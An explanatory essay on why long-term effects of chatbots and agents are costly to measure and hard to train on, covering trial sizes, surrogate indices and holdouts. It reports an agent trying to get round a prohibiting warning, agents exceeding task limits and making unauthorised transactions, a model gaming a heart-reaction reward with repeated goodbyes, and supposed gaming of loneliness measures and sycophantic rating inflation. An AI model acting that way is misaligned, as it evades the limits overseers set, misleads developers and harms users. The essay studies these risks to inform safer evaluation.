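The trials that followed people for several weeks all tested chatbots, which mainly produce text. Companies now also offer agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, each have their own computer in the cloud and can continue recurring work on their own. They use connected tools and follow up by text message, email and Slack as well as in ChatGPT. By early December, dots had been available for little more than two months, so nobody can yet know how people fare after using one for a year.

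OpenAI's tests of dots include a setting of up to one year, but the year is simulated. The model gets a deadline, a clock and a way to wait, and no person uses the agent during that time. In one test, where a warning prohibited an action, the model tried to get round the warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute time budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting is further from the model's training, and that the lower figure may reflect less effort rather than better behaviour.

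Another test suggests that errors do accumulate as an agent takes on more work. OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks in which the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task to an unrelated one, in 8.6% of seven-task series and 19.7% of twelve-task series. If the risk were the same for every task, the rate for the longer series would be about 14%. The difference might be chance, but it might also mean that the agent loses track of its limits as tasks pile up.

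Users are supposed to catch some mistakes by approving important actions. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, instructions about when to ask for approval cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests measure whether the agent asks, but not whether a person reads the request. If an agent asks for approval five times a day and one request in 100 is a mistake, the user receives about 1.5 mistaken requests a month. Someone who reads only a third of the requests but approves them all would miss about one mistake a month. A long-term study could insert harmless mistakes and measure whether people catch fewer in the sixth month than in the first.

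Agents will probably make some delayed outcomes easier to measure. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the chat logs usually don't show whether the user booked it. When an agent books the room, its records can also include a cancellation or refund. Researchers could compare how often people reverse an agent's purchases with how often they reverse their own. The records would miss some unwanted purchases, since a user who never looks at her bank statement will not ask for a refund. They would also contain more private information than most chats, so the companies' privacy concerns would apply even more strongly.

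## Why late outcomes are costly to collect and hard to train on

Immediate ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, because users just click a button. To measure a late outcome, someone has to find the same people again weeks or months later, and detecting a small effect requires a lot of people.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, measure an outcome once and test for a difference at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each group needs

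n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Researchers also have to recruit extra people because some will drop out. In the two-week withdrawal experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 29% of participants did not answer the last follow-up, and the table uses the same rate.

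| Effect size (d) | People needed per group at the end | People to recruit per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 170 | 250 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 550 | 1,110 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,210 | 4,420 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,850 | 17,700 |

Recruiting more people restores the sample size but does not remove the bias that dropout can cause. By the same formula, the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, with about 340 people in each of four groups, had roughly a 74% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 in a simple comparison of two groups.

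A study needs fewer people if it also measures everyone at the start. Researchers can multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. With r = 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. But the correlation usually weakens over time, and with r = 0.4 the study needs about 1,320 per group.

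Rare harms are much more expensive to study. If a chatbot doubles the rate of a crisis from one user in 1,000 to two, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group, before allowing for attrition, to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

### Payments, welfare checks and stored conversations

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 1,250 who met their criteria, and half took part. Participants received $22.25 for completing the surveys, on top of the bonuses for giving up AI. If everyone had earned the maximum, the payments would have totaled about $40,000, or $64 per person. At that rate, paying the 4,420 people in the table would cost about $280,000. That would be a large expense for a university team, though not for a company that trains leading models.

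Trials that might harm participants also need staff to look after them. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of friendly chatbots went through ethics reviews at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers monitored participants' welfare, sent them educational material every week and explained the purpose of the study at the end. Participants used the harm-reporting button only for technical problems, but the researchers could not have known this in advance.

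A late outcome is also of little use for training unless the conversation that led to it still exists. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and deleting old chats protects users if the company's systems are breached. Suppose a company deletes conversations after 30 days and a user discovers on day 90 that the model's advice was wrong. She can report the failure, but the company can no longer see what the model wrote. It could keep a few scores for each conversation instead of the text, such as how often the model agreed with the user, but it could not later measure anything it hadn't thought to score at the time.

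Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change what they have agreed to during a study. They also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before the company receives it. The noise makes small effects harder to detect, so stronger privacy protection may require more participants.

### Trials take longer than releases

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Earlier that year, it had released four of its faster and cheaper Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Some releases change which model ordinary users get. Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app (Constantin, *3x the speed and 60% of the cost*,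 2026), so anyone still running a trial of Argon in the app would have lost the model partway through.

A four-week trial also takes much longer than four weeks to run and publish. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between 4 April and 25 June 2025 and published the results that December. Training is far quicker. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on users' reactions. One round took one to two days on 256 specialised chips, so 14 to 28 rounds could fit into four weeks.

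If the company keeps the old model running for trial participants, the result will be valid, but it will apply to a model that most users no longer have.

### When a result carries over to a new model

An old result may no longer apply to a model even if the model's name hasn't changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with another team's from mid-August. ChatGPT-5's balance of good and bad behaviours had completely reversed, while GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

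Results are more likely to carry over to other models when the harm comes from something the user stops doing. Students who practised maths with GPT Base probably learned less because it let them skip the hard part. Any model that gives answers allows this, and a more capable one allows it in more subjects.

Results about a model's manner need more care. Kirk and colleagues estimated that chatbots were becoming more relationship-seeking by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. One unit of their steering dose corresponded to 2.39 points, so the trend equals a dose increase of about 0.4 a year. The median chatbot released in 2025 was at 0.28. If the trend continued, the median would reach about 0.7 a year later, beyond the dose of 0.5 at which attachment peaked. A developer who remembered only that friendlier chatbots increase attachment would then wrongly expect more friendliness to increase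 it further. The trend may well have changed since.

### One outcome, thousands of answers

To train a model on an outcome, the developer has to work out which answers to make more likely. This is the credit assignment problem. A user who has 300 conversations a year, with ten answers in each, receives 3,000 answers but may fill in only one loneliness questionnaire, at the end of the year.

If a model's flattery raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations over the year and every answer contributes equally, each answer adds about 0.00003 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, detecting the effect of one answer would take about 14 billion people in each group. Training a chess program poses a similar problem, since a game has many moves and one result. But the program can play millions of games against itself, while nobody can replay a user's year with one answer changed.

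The developer can instead attribute outcomes to a whole version of the model by randomly assigning people to versions and comparing the groups. But a trial with thousands of participants yields a single comparison, and it does not show which of the version's behaviours to change. By contrast, Han and colleagues had a million labelled answers to train their reward model.

Credit assignment is much easier when the outcome results from a single conversation. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, eight people gave a second rating 71 times within two weeks. At that rate, about 11,000 people would supply 100,000 second ratings in two weeks, enough to be useful in training. It may be hard to find that many people willing to install software that reads their email. The method works for a hotel booking but not for a gradual loss of friends, which doesn't result from a single conversation.

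### Sparse and confounded labels

Labels can be scarce even when the outcome is an immediate reaction. Han and colleagues at Meta trained on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of messages receive one, so the 100,000 hearts in the training data correspond to about 100 million messages. The team warns that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model.

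They chose hearts partly because giving them seemed to predict retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of a user's first-day messages that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The analysis adjusted for the number of messages the user sent on the first day and other factors. But cheerful people who like new technology may both give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the model writes.

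This problem is even worse for measures of well-being. People who ask about grief will usually be less happy three months later than people who ask about holidays. If a developer used later well-being directly as the reward, conversations about holidays would score higher, and the model might learn to change the subject when someone mentions a death. To avoid this, the developer would have to compare different answers given to similar people, and preferably assign them at random.

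The model can also change what people want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier chatbot left people more interested in AI companionship. If a company rewards a model for satisfying the wishes users have at the end of the year, it also rewards the model for creating wishes that are easy to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues point out that existing training methods assume people's preferences are fixed, and the *RLHS* formula does the same. Judging the model by the goals users had at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also change for good reasons; a student who came for quick answers may end up enjoying the subject.

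### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists have the same problem when they evaluate schools or job training, whose benefits may take decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements, called surrogate outcomes, to predict the late outcome.

Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records who received the treatment and the early measurements, but not the late outcome. The other covers people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known, even if nobody recorded whether they received the treatment. Researchers use this second set to estimate the surrogate index:

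μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average late outcome Y among people with early measurements s and background characteristics x, such as age. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. With random assignment,

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with treatment − average μ(S, X) without it

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

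- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the late outcome. The early measurements must therefore capture every route by which the treatment has its effect.
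- **Comparability:** the same early measurements and background go with the same late outcomes in both sets of data.

Researchers cannot test surrogacy or comparability with these data alone, because the data don't include both the treatment and the late outcome for anyone. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on an old experiment with known results, a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme had raised participants' average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They built the index from data on people in three other parts of California and checked how early they could have used it to estimate this effect accurately.

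| Early data used | Average effect up to then (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, anyone who assumed that the effect so far would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by almost double. The index's estimate was close because it used other people's records to estimate how much early employment was worth over nine years. With only three months of data, its estimate was far too low.

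The method is not always so accurate. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compares it with the actual results of nine long trials in development economics and finds that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because some important early measurements were missing. Its standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes. An error of 0.05 may not matter for a large anti-poverty programme, but it could hide half of the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, which was only 0.10.

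### How flattery breaks the prediction

Suppose a chatbot company has a year of records on its users. Those who rated the chatbot one point higher in their first week were 0.2 standard deviations better off six months later, because the ratings mostly reflected useful advice. The company now tests a sycophantic model whose flattery raises first-week ratings from 7.0 to 7.5, but whose advice is no more useful than before.

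| | Old model | Sycophantic model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-week rating | 7.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Predicted outcome at six months | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Actual outcome at six months | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, all of which is error. Surrogacy fails because people who give the same rating today fare differently later, depending on which model they used. A 7.5 for the old model probably reflects good advice, while a 7.5 for the new one may reflect average advice plus flattery.

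Testing more users would only make the company more confident in the error. If the company treats the 0.2 as exact, then with 10,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of two points in the ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted benefit would run from about 0.09 to 0.11. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experts on online experiments, also warns that such intervals are often narrow but leave out errors in the assumptions.

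A better set of early measurements helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks but not purchases, and suggest also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website. The chatbot company could ask users after a week whether the advice had worked. Suppose that with this answer in the index, an extra point of rating adds only 0.05 to the predicted benefit. The new model does no better on the added question, so its predicted benefit falls from 0.10 to 0.025. The index would still overrate a model whose flattery also makes people think bad advice worked.

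Hidden differences between people can make the surrogate index fail even if the early measurements capture every way a change affects the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases early engagement but lowers later retention. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both develop corrections for hidden differences, but each correction requires its own assumptions.

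### Long-running holdout groups

Online advertising and recommendation companies have dealt with late effects for more than a decade. One of their methods is the long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not get a change, or a series of changes, for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, and collected several experiments in which the early result was misleading.

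| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
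| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

Most of the experts thought that complete reversals like the first three are rare and that the published examples exaggerate how common they are. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) analyses 200 Netflix experiments and finds that launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. It concludes that being able to run more tests is probably worth the occasional mistake.

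This record is less reassuring for chatbots. The reversals are concentrated among changes to content quality, and sycophancy resembles clickbait because both please people at first without giving them what they came for. The platforms also mostly predicted later activity from earlier activity, whereas a company that wants to know about loneliness has to predict something its records do not contain. Teams tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so there is less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

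Holdouts largely solve the sample-size problem for a big company. If a chatbot has 100 million users, 1% of them is a million people. Even if only 5% of each group answered a questionnaire, two groups of a million would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. The main drawbacks are that the company has to run an old model for longer and withhold improvements from some users. Safety fixes should go to everyone, even if this makes the comparison less clean.

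After six months, the other users will have received several new models, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. It can show that the company's products are making people lonelier, but not which update is responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, but conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

### Putting late outcomes into the reward

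Recommendation companies also train on later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that learns from what users went on to do, especially actions such as saving or downloading a picture. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives an earlier example from marketing. Choosing which customers to target by revenue in the first six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. Targeting based on a surrogate index gave better results, measured by revenue at 18 months.

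Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for language models. They want developers to turn longitudinal measures of users into either a score or a constraint during training. In simplified form, the two options are:

score: maximise R + wL

constraint: maximise R, subject to H ≤ h

R is the ordinary reward, L is an estimate of long-term benefit and w is its weight. H is an estimate of long-term harm and h is the most the developer will accept. Because L is part of the score, the model can always gain by raising it further. The limit on H has no effect once the model meets it, so it creates less pressure to exploit errors in the estimate. The proposal, which has not been tested, also includes collecting people's preferences over longer periods and adjusting a model's instructions during use when signs of harm pass a threshold.

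Training a model on a stand-in for a late outcome can backfire, as Meta's experiment with hearts shows. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal because they correlated with users coming back. Giving the signal a high weight raised Love reactions by 28% in an A/B test, but the model's helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to someone whose message was unclear. A lower weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% without the repeated goodbyes.

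Models can exploit long-term measures in similar ways. If a program estimates loneliness from users' messages, a model can lower the estimate by discouraging people from talking about being lonely. If the measure is satisfaction after a year, the model can raise the score by lowering people's expectations or persuading them that they are doing well. Developers would also be slow to notice, because each check takes months. Hindsight simulation avoids the wait, but the model can then exploit the simulator's errors.

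Some outcomes are much harder to fake. A model trained to raise students' scores on an exam they take six months later, without its help, would probably have to teach them something, though it might teach only what is on the exam. Training on late outcomes therefore makes most sense where someone can measure the result independently of both the model and the user's opinion of it.

### Late evidence as a test or a veto

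For outcomes measured by self-report, such as loneliness and dependence, it is safer to use the late evidence to design quick tests than to train on it. Suppose a three-month trial finds that people see less of their friends when a chatbot always takes their side in quarrels. The company can then write a few hundred prompts about quarrels and count how often each new model sides with the user. The test takes minutes, so the company can run it before each release, even on a two-week schedule, and hold back any model that fails.

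Such a test covers only the behaviour that the trial varied. A new model might keep people from their friends in some other way, for example by being available by voice all day. Sigerson and colleagues found that early measures work well only for changes similar to those in past experiments and can go out of date, so the company would have to repeat the long trial from time to time. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measurements that have matched late results across several studies. Developers and researchers could build one for chatbots too.

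A veto also puts less optimization pressure on the measure than training does. Meta's training runs took about 10,000 steps, each pushing the model towards a higher reward, whereas a veto only decides whether a finished model is released. This protection weakens with repeated attempts. If a harmful model has a 20% chance of passing by luck and the company submits five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company can reduce this risk by capping the number of attempts in advance and keeping the test prompts from the team that trains the model.
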